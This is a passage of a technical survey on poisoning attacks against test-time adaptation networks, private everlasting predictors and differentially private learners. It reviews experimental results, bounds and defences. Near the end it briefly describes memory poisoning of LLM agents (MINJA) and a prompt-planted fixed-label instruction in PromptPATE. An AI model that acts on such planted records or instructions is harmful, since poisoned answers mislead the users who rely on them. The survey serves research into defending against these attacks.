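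At the end of round two, LabelBoost has plenty of legitimate queries, but it has to choose their labels by comparing rules on the poisoned training set. Every cut-off above the single low reading gets a perfect score on that set, so LabelBoost picks one at random, with equal probability for each gap between neighbouring patients' readings. If half of the patients are ill, the chosen cut-off misclassifies between 0 and 50 per cent of all patients, and 25 per cent on average. From round three on, the predictor learns this arbitrary cut-off with increasing precision. More legitimate queries cannot correct it, because they arrive without labels and the hospital's correctly labelled records are no longer used after round one.

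Queries made without hostile intent could have a similar effect. A hospital might first use its predictor to screen healthy young adults, none of whom have readings near the cut-off, and open it to other patients later. The screening queries would be correctly labelled, but they would make a poor training set for diagnosing the later patients.

For this kind of damage, the timing of hostile queries matters more than their total number. Each round is more than eight times as long as the one before, so by the end of round five the queries from round one make up at most about 0.02 per cent of all the queries received so far. An attacker who spread the same number of queries evenly over the five rounds would hardly have changed any of the training sets.

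## What have experiments shown about poisoning through test inputs?

Researchers have attacked neural networks that use test-time adaptation, which means they keep adjusting to the unlabelled inputs they receive in use. Engineers use it because a network trained on clear photographs does badly on foggy or blurred ones. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The network labelled 93 per cent of new pictures correctly, but only 19.2 per cent of pictures with very low contrast. After it adapted to 40 batches of unlabelled low-contrast pictures, its accuracy on such pictures rose to 84.3 per cent.

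None of the systems in these experiments has the privacy guarantees of private everlasting prediction. Both Naor and colleagues and Stemmer proved theorems about their predictors but reported no experiments. Nobody else seems to have published a test of an implementation of either the original or the robust version.

The networks also differ from these predictors in when they answer. Many adaptation methods collect a batch of inputs and adapt to the whole batch before labeling it, so a malicious image can corrupt the labels of other images in its own batch. A query to a private everlasting predictor can affect only later answers, so attacks that damage later batches are more comparable to poisoning such a predictor.

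### How one user's image affects another user's answer

Most of the attacked networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network on a common scale. Such a layer takes a number $z$ computed from an image and replaces it with

$$z' = a\cdot\frac{z-\bar z}{s}+b.$$

Here $\bar z$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of that number over many images, and $a$ and $b$ are parameters learned in training. A network that does not adapt keeps using the mean and standard deviation computed from its training images. Fog or blur shifts the numbers, so the training values no longer fit. Test-time batch normalisation, the simplest remedy, recomputes the mean and standard deviation from each batch of test images.

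Every image in the batch then affects how the network scales all the others. Suppose a batch has 190 legitimate images, on which $z$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ten hostile images that each give $z=20$. The mean of the whole batch is then 1 and its standard deviation is about 4.5. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, a legitimate image with $z=1$ comes out at 0 instead of 1, and one with $z=-1$ comes out at about $-0.45$ instead of $-1$. The later layers therefore receive a difference between these two images that is less than a quarter of its proper size.

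TENT, an adaptation method that many later ones build on, also retrains $a$ and $b$. It has no labels to learn from, so it uses the entropy of the network's own predictions,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $k$. Entropy is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads it evenly. For each batch, TENT changes $a$ and $b$ by one small step that lowers the average entropy, which makes the network more confident. This usually helps if the images are legitimate and most predictions are already right. But an attacker can design an image that leaves the network undecided. The step is then large, and it may well make the network more confident of a wrong label.

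In the version of TENT that Cong and colleagues describe, the new values of $a$ and $b$ take effect from the next batch, so a hostile image disturbs its own batch through the mean and standard deviation, and later batches through $a$ and $b$.

### Harm within the same batch

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, assumed an attacker who knows the network's current parameters and can see the other users' images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. The attacker starts with a few images of its own, calculates the mean and standard deviation the full batch would have, and checks how the network would then label a chosen victim's image. It adjusts its own images' pixels to push that label towards the one it wants, then repeats the process. In most experiments, Wu and colleagues left the retraining of parameters out of this calculation because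 a single step changes them so little. They therefore designed the attack to work through the normalisation statistics.

An attacker who controlled 5 per cent of the test batch made the model assign a chosen wrong label to the victim's image without altering that image. The attack succeeded in over 92 per cent of attempts on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially distorted photographs.

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, varied the number of hostile images in batches of 200 from CIFAR10-C, the distorted version of CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-26 with test-time batch normalisation. The attack changed the victim's label as intended in 21.6 per cent of attempts with 10 hostile images, 42 per cent with 20, 84 per cent with 40, and almost 97 per cent with 60.

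Raising the error rate across all the legitimate images is harder than causing an error on one. With 40 hostile images in the batch, the error rate on the legitimate images rose from 14.9 to 31.0 per cent. On ImageNet-C, 20 hostile images raised the error rate from 66.6 to 81.5 per cent.

If a network uses only test-time batch normalisation, poisoned inputs affect only the batch they are in, because the network computes a new mean and standard deviation for each batch.

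### Harm to later inputs, and recovery

Cong and colleagues studied damage that persists. Their attacker knows which adaptation method the network uses but has neither its parameters nor its architecture, and never sees its answers. The attacker trains a separate network on similar pictures, designs hostile images against that, and submits them in the hope that they also work on the real target. Cong and colleagues tried this on four methods (for one of them, the attacker did not even need a network of its own):

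- **TTT** gives the network a second task, which is to guess whether a picture is upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The method turns the pictures itself, so it knows the right answer, and it retrains the network's shared layers on this task before labelling each input. The attacker adds noise that makes the rotation hard to guess. After 100 hostile images, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 labelled 27.0 per cent of blurred pictures correctly, 36.9 points fewer than before.
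- **DUA** keeps running averages of the normalisation statistics and updates them with every image. Plain random noise is enough to attack it. Ten noisy images reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on undistorted pictures from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, from 76.2 to 41.8 per cent. (The paper's introduction presents this as a result for TTT, but the detailed results show that it belongs to DUA.)
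- **TENT** lost 15.2 points on low-contrast pictures after 40 batches of 200 hostile images, with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.
- **RPL**, which resembles TENT but uses a training objective less sensitive to wrong predictions, lost 10.1 points in the same test.

In all these runs the network received only hostile images. Streams that mixed hostile and ordinary images did less damage. When each of 100 inputs to TTT had a 50 per cent chance of being hostile, accuracy on undistorted images was 88.5 per cent, against 93.4 per cent without an attack. When a fifth of the inputs to TENT were hostile over 40 batches, its accuracy fell by between 2.9 and 11.6 percentage points, depending on the distortion.

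The networks also recovered when legitimate images followed the hostile ones. Cong and colleagues fed DUA either 50 or 500 hostile images and then 500 legitimate ones, all blurred in the same way as the test images. Accuracy ended at 66.6 per cent with 50 hostile images and 66.2 per cent with 500, well above the 58.1 per cent of the same network without adaptation. When 500 legitimate images came first and 500 hostile ones second, accuracy ended at 44.4 per cent. The other three methods showed much the same pattern.

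The way DUA computes its running averages explains both the quick damage and the recovery. With the settings in these experiments, each of the first ten images after deployment gets a weight of 6 to 10 per cent, so ten hostile images at the start make up about 55 per cent of the averages. The weight then declines towards 0.5 per cent per image, and once 500 legitimate images have arrived, everything before them counts for at most about 8 per cent. DUA also changes less than 1 per cent of the network's parameters, so nearly everything the network learned from labelled pictures stays intact. After its first round, GenericBBL does not preserve earlier learning in this way.

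Cong and colleagues consider recovery inevitable under their attacks and leave the study of irreversible damage to future work. They add that even a temporary loss of accuracy can cause an accident, for instance in a car that adapts to the weather. A network can also lose its gains quickly. TTT gained 8.5 points from 5,000 legitimate images, then lost 22.6 points after 100 hostile ones.

To test whether damage accumulates, Park and colleagues placed hostile images in either a single batch or every batch. With 40 hostile images in a batch of 200, TENT's error rate on legitimate images was 28.1 per cent when a single batch was attacked and 35.7 per cent when every batch was. But the error rate of test-time batch normalisation, which carries nothing over between batches, also rose, from 31.0 to 35.3 per cent. More than half of TENT's increase may therefore have a cause other than accumulation.

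### Why the studies disagree about the danger

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that the earlier attacks exaggerated the risk because they assumed too much. An outsider cannot normally read the current parameters of a model that changes with every batch, look at other users' images, or fill the whole stream with hostile inputs before anyone else arrives. The four studies made quite different assumptions on these points:

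| Study | What the attacker knows of the model | What it sees of other users' inputs | Where the hostile inputs go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Current parameters | The images | In the victim's batch |
| Cong and colleagues | The adaptation method only | Nothing | Before, among or after legitimate inputs |
| Park and colleagues | Current parameters, adaptation method and defence | The images and their correct labels | In one batch or in every batch |
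| Su and colleagues | Original parameters, and answers to its own queries | Nothing | In batches between the legitimate ones |

Su and colleagues' own attacker uses the model's answers to train a copy that follows the model as it changes, and designs hostile images against the copy. These images have to do their damage in later batches, where an image that only distorts the statistics of its own batch has little effect. Su and colleagues therefore constrained the hostile images to resemble legitimate ones in the network's inner layers, so that the errors the network learns from them are more likely to carry over to later batches.

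They also modified the two attacks of 2023 to fit their conditions, with half of all inputs hostile. The error rates below, in per cent, are for legitimate images from CIFAR10-C when the hostile batches came at regular intervals. Without any adaptation, the error rate was 43.8 per cent.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Adapted attack of Wu and colleagues | Adapted attack of Cong and colleagues | Stronger of the two new attacks |
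|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7 | 26.0 | 33.8 | 73.9 |
| RPL | 21.0 | 21.9 | 22.4 | 72.4 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 23.4 | 45.2 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than people had believed. The table supports this for CoTTA and ROID, which kept nearly all the benefit of adapting even though every second input was hostile, but not for TENT and RPL, which ended up far worse than a network that never adapts. The contrast is weaker on ImageNet-C, where the worst attack on CoTTA raised its error rate from 63.0 to 68.8 per cent, and TENT's rose from 63.5 to 78.0.

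The attack of Wu and colleagues gave a single chosen image a chosen label over 92 per cent of the time. Su and colleagues instead measured errors on all legitimate images, and found that the attack raised TENT's error rate by about six points, so the two figures are not directly comparable. They also prevented the attacker from seeing the model or the other images, and put the hostile images in separate batches. We cannot tell from their comparison how much each change contributed to the difference in results.

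Their objection to Cong and colleagues is only partly fair. They classify that attack as happening before adaptation starts, but Cong and colleagues also mixed hostile inputs into the stream and sent them after thousands of legitimate ones. The newer attacker also has one advantage, because it knows the original parameters and sees the answers to its own queries.

Adaptation can also fail without an attacker. With no hostile inputs, TENT mislabelled 60.3 per cent of the images in CIFAR100-C, the distorted version of CIFAR-100, while the network without adaptation mislabelled 46.2 per cent. One of the older attacks that Su and colleagues tried on this dataset reduced TENT's error rate to 33.9 per cent.

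### Defences, and the attacks of 2026

Park and colleagues proposed MedBN, a defence that replaces the batch mean used for normalisation with the median. One extreme value can move the mean as far as the attacker likes, but the median stays within the range of the legitimate values if fewer than half of the values are hostile. In the example with ten hostile images out of 200, the mean moved from 0 to 1, but the median would move only to about 0.07 if the legitimate values follow a bell curve.

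With test-time batch normalisation, MedBN reduced the success rate of the attack on a single victim's label from 84 to 19 per cent on CIFAR10-C and from 98 to less than 1 per cent on ImageNet-C. Without an attack, it raised the error rate slightly, by 0.3 points on CIFAR10-C and 2.9 on ImageNet-C. The protection is incomplete because MedBN still computes the spread as an average of squared distances. In the example, the ten hostile images would inflate the standard deviation from 1 to about 4.6, much as before. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which defended strongly but greatly reduced accuracy.

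Discarding suspicious inputs worked less well. Several adaptation methods skip images on which the network is unsure. Park and colleagues found that their hostile images tended to have low entropy, meaning the network was confident about them, so they passed the filter. Hostile images made up 20 per cent of the batch before filtering and at least 15 per cent afterwards.

Cong and colleagues tested four defences on TTT. Reducing the number of colour levels, randomly resizing and padding the images, and compressing them as JPEGs all failed. Training the network on hostile images from the start protected it, but lowered its accuracy and made each pass through the training data take about 13 times as long.

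Su and colleagues had better results with measures that slow the network's learning or check its predictions. Under their high-entropy attack, plain entropy minimisation had an error rate of 73.9 per cent. Ignoring uncertain images reduced this to 35.9 per cent. Also requiring consistent predictions on altered copies of each image reduced it to 20.1 per cent, and adding a slowly moving average of the parameters reduced it to 19.8 per cent, about what TENT achieves when not under attack. Their other attack uses images that the network labels confidently but wrongly. Against it, ignoring uncertain images reduced the error only from 54.1 to 46.2 per cent, but all three measures together again reduced it to about 20 per cent.

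These measures look weaker against an attacker who wants to change only selected answers. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, designed hostile images that make the network mislabel any image carrying a certain mark, such as a small patch or a faint wave pattern, while leaving other answers mostly unchanged. The attacker knows the network's original parameters but not the adaptation method or other users' images. Someone still has to place the mark where the victims' cameras or applications will pick it up. The hostile and marked images must also be in the same batch, so the results concern harm within a batch.

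With TENT on CIFAR-10-C, a wave pattern alone produced the attacker's label in 2.9 per cent of cases, and adding the hostile images to the batch raised this to 89.6 per cent. Nguyen and Nguyen adapted a 2025 attack by Rifat and colleagues to the same goal, and it reached 54.8 per cent. Earlier attacks of this kind also pushed many other images towards the target label, which an operator could notice without knowing any correct answers. The new attack kept the overall distribution of labels close to normal.

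The attack still succeeded about 80 per cent of the time against MedBN. Nguyen and Nguyen's explanation is that an attacker searches for effective images by following gradients, which show how a small change to a pixel would affect the result. A median hardly responds to small changes in most values, so an attacker who searches through MedBN gets little guidance. Their attacker instead searches on the original network, with ordinary batch normalisation, and then uses the images against MedBN. If they are right, some of MedBN's earlier success came from making the search difficult, not from making the network robust. However, the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Park and colleagues' victims carried no mark.

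A moving average of the parameters, as in CoTTA, did better, cutting the attack's success rate to about 13 per cent. But the rate went back up to about 41 per cent when Nguyen and Nguyen blurred, cropped and flipped their hostile images, even though they had not designed the attack against moving averages. Su and colleagues found that CoTTA achieved a good error rate over all legitimate images, but this evidently does not extend to a few chosen ones.

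In June 2026, Koziak and Guo proposed a defence in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* that makes several randomly altered copies of each image, using some blurring or filtering to weaken fine-grained hostile noise. It measures how well the network's internal features agree across the copies, drops the copy that agrees least, and averages the predictions on the others. The adaptation method then learns from this average instead of from a single prediction. They report that the defence made several adaptation methods more resistant to attack on three image collections, with competitive accuracy when there was no attack.

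Koziak and Guo's attacker prepares its images in advance on a different network, and they say that an attacker who fully adapts to the defence remains an open challenge. Nguyen and Nguyen's method of getting past the moving average suggests that such an attacker might begin with hostile images that survive blurring and cropping.

Experiments still cover a narrow range of systems. The benchmarks used in 2026 are mostly those of 2023, and the networks are mostly modest-sized image classifiers with batch normalisation. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the work to federated systems, in which many users' devices adapt a shared model to their own data. Vision transformers and language models generally normalise each input separately, so one user's input cannot distort another's through batch statistics. Hostile inputs can still affect such a model if it retrains shared parameters on the inputs it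 receives.

### Poisoned unlabelled data and poisoned memories

An attacker can do something similar before a model goes into use. In semi-supervised learning, a model starts from a few labelled examples, guesses the labels of many unlabelled ones, and trains on its guesses. Nicholas Carlini attacked such learners in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) by inserting a series of unlabelled images that gradually blend from a correctly labelled picture of one class into a target picture of another. The learner labels the images nearest the known picture first, then their neighbours, until it gives the target the same label, which is wrong. Changing 0.1 per cent of the unlabelled data was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture. Unlike diluting GenericBBL's training set, Carlini's attack depends on the learner producing a wrong label.

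Some agents built on language models store records of earlier queries and answers, and consult similar records when answering new queries. If many users share this memory, one user's queries can affect another's answers even though the model's parameters never change. Shen Dong and colleagues described an attack of this kind, MINJA, in 2025. The attacker cannot access the memory directly and only sends queries, which lead the agent to write and store misleading records. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that earlier work, under idealised conditions, achieved success rates of over 95 per cent in getting the records stored and 70 per cent in changing later answers. When the memory already held legitimate records, the attack was much less effective.

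## Does privacy by itself limit the damage?

Private everlasting prediction limits how much any one query can affect the answers to the others, so a single hostile query cannot make those answers noticeably worse. The same reasoning extends to several hostile queries, but the protection weakens exponentially as their number grows.

### How the protection weakens with each hostile query

Suppose the hospital's predictor receives only legitimate queries, and with probability 99 per cent its error never exceeds 1 per cent. The bad event is that it misdiagnoses more than 2 per cent of about 10,000 later patients. With so many patients, chance alone would almost never double the error rate, so the probability $\beta$ of the bad event is about 0.01.

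An attacker now replaces $k$ earlier queries with hostile ones, having decided in advance which to replace and with what. To see the effect, make the replacements one at a time. Each step changes a single query, so the definition of privacy applies to it. If $p_j$ is the probability of the bad event after $j$ replacements, then

$$p_j \leq e^{\varepsilon}p_{j-1}+\delta, \qquad p_0 = \beta.$$

Two steps give at most $e^{2\varepsilon}\beta + e^{\varepsilon}\delta + \delta$, and $k$ steps give

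$$p_k \leq e^{k\varepsilon}\beta + \left(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right)\delta \leq e^{k\varepsilon}\beta + k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta.$$

This property is called group privacy. It holds only for events that are visible in the answers to the other queries, because the privacy game of Naor and colleagues hides the answer to the query that changes. The bound also covers an attacker who chooses hostile queries based on earlier answers, as long as the positions of those queries in the stream are fixed. If we make the replacements in order of arrival, every query after the changed one is legitimate, so no later query depends on the hidden answer.

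With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.01$ and a negligible $\delta$, the bound rises as follows:

| Hostile queries $k$ | Bound on the probability of the bad event |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 0.074 |
| 40 | 0.546 |
| 46 | 0.995 |
| 47 or more | above 1, so no guarantee |

Ten hostile queries less than triple the risk, but 47 make the bound on it useless. In general, the bound is useful only while the number of hostile queries, $k$, is below $\ln(1/\beta)/\varepsilon$. Making the predictor a hundred times more reliable, with $\beta = 0.0001$, would only raise the limit from 47 queries to 93.

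Privacy alone cannot guarantee a better bound than this, because some private predictors reach it exactly. One example learns from the hospital's records and ignores its queries, apart from one built-in flaw. After 10,000 queries, it counts how many gave a reading of exactly zero, which no real patient has. It adds Laplace noise of scale 10 to the count and, if the result exceeds 39.12, predicts that every later patient is healthy. Replacing one query changes the count by at most 1, so the queries have privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$. Without an attack, the noise triggers the flaw with probability 0.01. If an attacker submits $k$ zeros, for any $k$ up to 39, the probability is $e^{0.1k}\times 0.01$, which is exactly the group-privacy bound. A hundred zeros, or 1 per cent of the queries, trigger the flaw almost every time.

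### Why a fixed share of hostile queries is too many

If 1 per cent of 10,000 queries are hostile, the bound multiplies $\beta$ by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If 1 per cent of a million are hostile, the factor is $e^{1000}$. To withstand a fixed share of hostile queries through privacy alone, a predictor would need a failure probability that shrinks exponentially with the number of queries.

GenericBBL cannot reach such probabilities, whatever $\beta$ its operator chooses. In the May 2023 version, a round lasts for $25{,}600/\varepsilon$ queries per training example. If a share $\eta$ of the queries is hostile and the training set has $|S|$ examples, then $k\varepsilon = 25{,}600\,\eta\,|S|$, and the bound is useful only if this is less than $\ln(1/\beta)$. But the published formula always makes $|S|$ larger than $\ln(1/\beta)$. The bound therefore fails once one query in 25,600 is hostile,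 and in practice at a much smaller share, because the formula makes $|S|$ far larger than $\ln(1/\beta)$. Later rounds do not help, because the algorithm halves its allowed failure probability from one round to the next while the number of queries grows more than eightfold.

GenericBBL can therefore be private and still be vulnerable to these attacks. Privacy limits the influence of each query separately, but the attacks combine the small influences of a great many queries. With the first-round error target of 0.001 used earlier, exhausting the budget takes more than 1,600 hostile queries for every training example, and serious harm by dilution or by replacing a round takes even more. A successful dilution makes everyone's answers worse, but nobody can tell from those answers whether any particular query was sent.

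### Private training as a defence against poisoned records

Most research on privacy as a defence concerns poisoned training sets, where an attacker may be able to choose the labels as well as the inputs. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, assumed an attacker who can alter up to $k$ records and knows the whole training set and the learning algorithm, but not the random noise the algorithm will draw. They measured the attacker's progress by the expected value of a quantity the attacker tries to reduce, such as the squared distance between the learned model and the model the attacker wants.

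They applied the privacy definition $k$ times, as above, to prove that under pure differential privacy an attacker who alters $k$ records cannot bring a non-negative cost below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its original value. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker must alter at least 7 records to halve the cost and at least 24 to cut it to a tenth. The cost can never reach zero under pure privacy, but the weaker guarantee of approximate privacy allows it to reach zero after a finite number of changes.

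Ma and colleagues then attacked two kinds of private model, logistic regression and ridge regression, using gradients to find damaging changes to the data. On a set of 317 artificial points, altering ten had little effect. The attacks grew stronger as the number of altered points rose from 20 to 100, and as $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.1 to 0.5. Altering 100 records in a set of 1,598 red wines pushed the predicted quality of a poor wine towards the top of the scale. That model had $\varepsilon = 1$, so the theorem guaranteed only that the cost would stay above $e^{-100}$ of its original value, which is effectively no protection.

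The attacks generally did much less damage than the theorem allows. Ma and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the theorem assumes only that the learner is private, so a bound for a particular learner might be tighter, or their attacks may have been too weak.

*Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (Vos, Vos and colleagues, 2023) uses the same theorem to limit how much poisoning can reduce accuracy. A decision tree classifies an input by a series of simple tests, such as whether a reading is below some value. If an $\varepsilon$-private method for growing trees has expected accuracy $A$ on clean data, its expected accuracy is still at least $e^{-x\varepsilon}A$ after an attacker poisons $x$ records.

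The guarantees were weak on realistic data. Vos and colleagues calculated them for their own method, PrivaTree, on 16 datasets with two classes of roughly equal size, where a coin toss would be right half the time. With 0.1 per cent of the records poisoned and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the guaranteed accuracy was above 50 per cent on only three datasets, and was at most 52.9 per cent. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it was below 50 per cent on all 16. The guarantees were weaker for larger datasets because the bound depends on the number of poisoned records, and 0.1 per cent of a larger dataset is more records.

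Choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$ strengthens the guarantee but usually costs accuracy. On MagicTelescope, one of the 16 datasets, the figures for PrivaTree were:

| $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy on clean data | Guaranteed with 0.1% poisoned | Guaranteed with 0.5% poisoned | Guaranteed with 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 52.9% | 34.4% | 20.1% |
| 0.1 | 65.4% | 24.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

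An ordinary decision tree, without privacy, reached 78.1 per cent on the same dataset.

In an actual attack, the private trees resisted poisoning far better than their guarantees required. Vos and colleagues trained trees to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 11,200 images. Their attacker copied some zeros, added a small pattern in one corner, and labelled the copies as ones, so that a tree would learn to classify any zero with the pattern as a one. Against an ordinary tree, the attack worked almost every time with only 0.01 per cent of the training set poisoned, or about one image. Against private trees, it worked less than 20 per cent of the time on average, even with 1 per cent poisoned. For that many poisoned images, the theorem's upper limit on the success rate is at least 67 per cent with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and practically 100 per cent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

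This result is encouraging, but it comes from one fixed attack on an easy task, and an attacker who knew how PrivaTree works might do better. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 99.6 per cent for the ordinary tree to 95.1 per cent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 77.7 per cent with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Vos and colleagues warn against treating differential privacy as a complete solution.

Deep Partition Aggregation, a method without privacy, gave stronger guarantees. It trains 1,000 trees on separate parts of the data and lets them vote. One poisoned record can change only one vote, so overturning a unanimous decision takes about 500 poisoned records. GenericBBL's models vote in a similar way, but this does not protect it when a fixed share of the queries is hostile. It distributes queries at random over its chunks, so if the chunks are large, nearly every chunk receives some hostile queries.

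### When privacy does imply robustness

In statistical estimation, some private methods can withstand a much larger share of bad data. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, considered an adversary who inspects the whole dataset and then corrupts a fraction $\eta$ of it in any way. They proved that if a private method succeeds with very high probability on clean data, it also stays accurate on data corrupted this way.

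The proof again relies on group privacy. Corrupting $\eta n$ of $n$ records multiplies the failure probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon\eta n}$. If the method fails on clean data with probability well below $e^{-\varepsilon\eta n}$, it will rarely fail on the corrupted data either. The argument needs pure privacy or an exponentially small $\delta$, because the bound multiplies $\delta$ by a similar factor. Georgiev and Hopkins note that researchers usually let $\delta$ shrink only polynomially, which is not enough.

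Such tiny failure probabilities are affordable for some methods and not for others. Let $A$ stand for the difficulty of the problem, keep the allowed error fixed, and ignore constants. Suppose that one method needs

$$n = \frac{A+\ln(1/\beta)}{\varepsilon}$$

records. With twice as many as it would need for a moderate $\beta$, it can reach $\beta = e^{-\varepsilon n/2}$, and it then tolerates any corrupted fraction comfortably below one half. Suppose that another needs $n = A\ln(1/\beta)/\varepsilon$. The same calculation gives only $\beta = e^{-\varepsilon n/A}$, so this method tolerates a fraction of less than $1/A$, which is tiny for a hard problem.

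Georgiev and Hopkins found both kinds among methods for sparse mean estimation, where the task is to estimate the averages of $d$ quantities when at most $s$ of them differ from zero. One of their new methods needs a number of records that grows with $s^2 + \log(1/\beta)$, and the theorem makes it robust. A simpler and faster one needs $s^2\log(1/\beta)$, and the theorem does not apply. (In this problem the tolerated fraction is not quite constant, because it shrinks with powers of the logarithm of $d$ and of the possible size of the averages.)

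The link also means that some private methods need more records. Without privacy or robustness, a fast algorithm can solve the sparse problem with about $s\log d$ records. Under a standard kind of hardness conjecture, any fast robust algorithm needs about $s^2$. A private algorithm with a sufficiently small failure probability is robust, so the same limit applies to fast private algorithms of this kind. Testing whether $d$ quantities are uncorrelated and have unit variance also takes more records with privacy, and this result holds without any conjecture and regardless of computing time. About $d$ records are enough without privacy, but a private test with a very high success probability needs on the order of $d^2$.

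Conversely, Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei observed in 2009 that robust estimators are a good starting point for private ones, because both kinds must change little when someone alters a few records. Hopkins, Gautam Kamath and others later published a general way to convert robust estimators into private ones.

These results do not carry over to everlasting prediction. An estimator produces one output from a dataset of fixed size, so its designer can choose $\beta$ to suit the number of records. An everlasting predictor must meet a single guarantee, with one fixed $\beta$, over an unlimited stream. If a constant share of the queries is hostile, the number of hostile queries eventually exceeds $\ln(1/\beta)/\varepsilon$ for any $\beta$ above zero.

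### Does poisoning weaken privacy?

A correct privacy guarantee holds for every possible dataset, so poisoning cannot break it. But most predictors leak less than their guarantee permits, and poisoning may bring the leakage closer to that limit. *Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on four systems that train or assemble many voters, add noise to their vote counts, and return the label with the highest noisy count.

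A privacy proof gives an upper bound on leakage to any attacker, while an audit gives a lower bound by showing how much a particular attacker learned. The auditor prepares two training sets that differ in one record, runs the predictor many times on each, and compares the answers. If some answer came up in 60 per cent of the runs with the record and 30 per cent without it, and $\delta$ is zero, then $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, before allowing for sampling error. An audit result above the proven bound would mean there is a mistake in the proof or the program, but a low result does not prove that the system is safe, because a better attacker might learn more.

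Each noisy answer leaks so little that Chadha and colleagues needed about 100 million trials per query to measure the leakage. Retraining 200 or more models for every trial would have been impractical, so for the systems that train models, they estimated how often a model would vote for each label and then simulated the votes. They expressed leakage in Rényi differential privacy, a variant of differential privacy in which the losses from successive answers add up.

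They compared three attackers:

- one who adds an ordinary record to the training set and then sends the same query over and over;
- one who adds a poisoned record, usually a mislabelled copy of the query, and also repeats that query;
- one who adds a poisoned record but sees only the answers to ordinary test queries.

| System | What casts a vote | Leakage when the attacker repeats a query | Leakage with ordinary queries |
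|---|---|---|---|
| PATE | A model trained on a random part of the data | Lowest of the first three systems, but higher with a poisoned record than with an ordinary one | Negligible |
| CaPC | A model trained on one participant's own data | Higher than PATE, and similar for both kinds of record | Higher than PATE |
| PromptPATE | A language model whose prompt contains one training example | Close to the maximum, and similar for both kinds of record | Highest of the first three systems |
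| Private-kNN | Each of the training examples most similar to the query | Similar for both kinds of record | Lower than with a repeated query |

The ranking depends on how easily one record can change a vote. PATE shuffles its data at random before training, so an attacker cannot predict which other records will share a model with the added one, or whether that model's vote will change. A mislabelled record changes the vote more reliably than an ordinary one. CaPC divides the data in a fixed way, so the effect is more predictable. In PromptPATE, a single example determines how the language model votes, and an attacker can replace it with an instruction to give the same label whatever the input. This changes one vote on many queries, so it leaks a significant amount of information even when the queries are ordinary.

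The attacker's control over the queries mattered in all four systems. The voters agree on most ordinary queries, and a clear majority reveals little about any one vote. But an attacker can pick a query on which the added record makes a difference, and repeat it until the noise averages out. Chadha and colleagues point out that storing and reusing the first answer would limit this attack, although an attacker might get around that by switching to similar inputs, as with GenericBBL.

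The proven bounds were often well above the measured leakage, and this was only partly because the attacks were weak. For the first three systems, Chadha and colleagues also calculated the exact leakage from the votes that each attack produced. It was lower than the existing proof's bound for the same votes, so the proof itself was too pessimistic. With ordinary queries, a further gap remained between the exact calculation and what the attackers learned, and stronger poisoning might close some of it. In PATE, a more elaborate search for damaging records did no better than simple mislabelling. In Private-kNN, by contrast, giving the attacker direct control of the numbers that represent a text inside the system, instead of a choice among real texts, doubled the leakage on the text datasets. (The published comparisons convert Rényi losses to ordinary values of $\varepsilon$ with a formula that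 is valid only for upper bounds, so the rankings are more reliable than the values.)

None of the four systems learns from its queries, and the attacker in these audits had to place a record in the training set. In an everlasting predictor, a hostile query can become a training example, so an attacker would need only access to the interface. However, the attacker would not control the query's label, and most of the poisoned records in the audits worked because they were mislabelled. The privacy proof covers such an attacker, but an audit would be needed to measure how much of the permitted leakage a real attacker could cause.

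Chadha and colleagues also outline an audit with several poisoned records but leave it to future work. An attacker who changes $m$ records may learn more, but group privacy also permits more leakage. With Gaussian noise, the permitted Rényi loss grows with $m^2$, whereas the loss from additional answers grows only linearly. Ten poisoned records in one PATE model would therefore have to change its vote on at least 100 ordinary queries to give stronger evidence of leakage than a single record does. In CaPC, however, each participant supplies all the data for one model. A participant who poisons every record it holds still changes only one vote per query, so the permitted leakage is the same as for a single record.

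## What does robustness require, and what does it cost in general?

Privacy alone cannot keep a predictor accurate when a fixed share of its queries is hostile. Stemmer therefore made resistance to hostile queries part of the accuracy requirement. He sketched a proof that every concept class of finite VC dimension has a predictor that meets the new requirement if it is given more labelled examples.

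### The definition

Compared with private everlasting prediction, only the stream of queries changes. With probability $\gamma$, a query is a fresh draw from the target distribution $D$. Otherwise an adversary $F$ chooses it, and may base the choice on everything that has gone into the predictor and come out of it so far:

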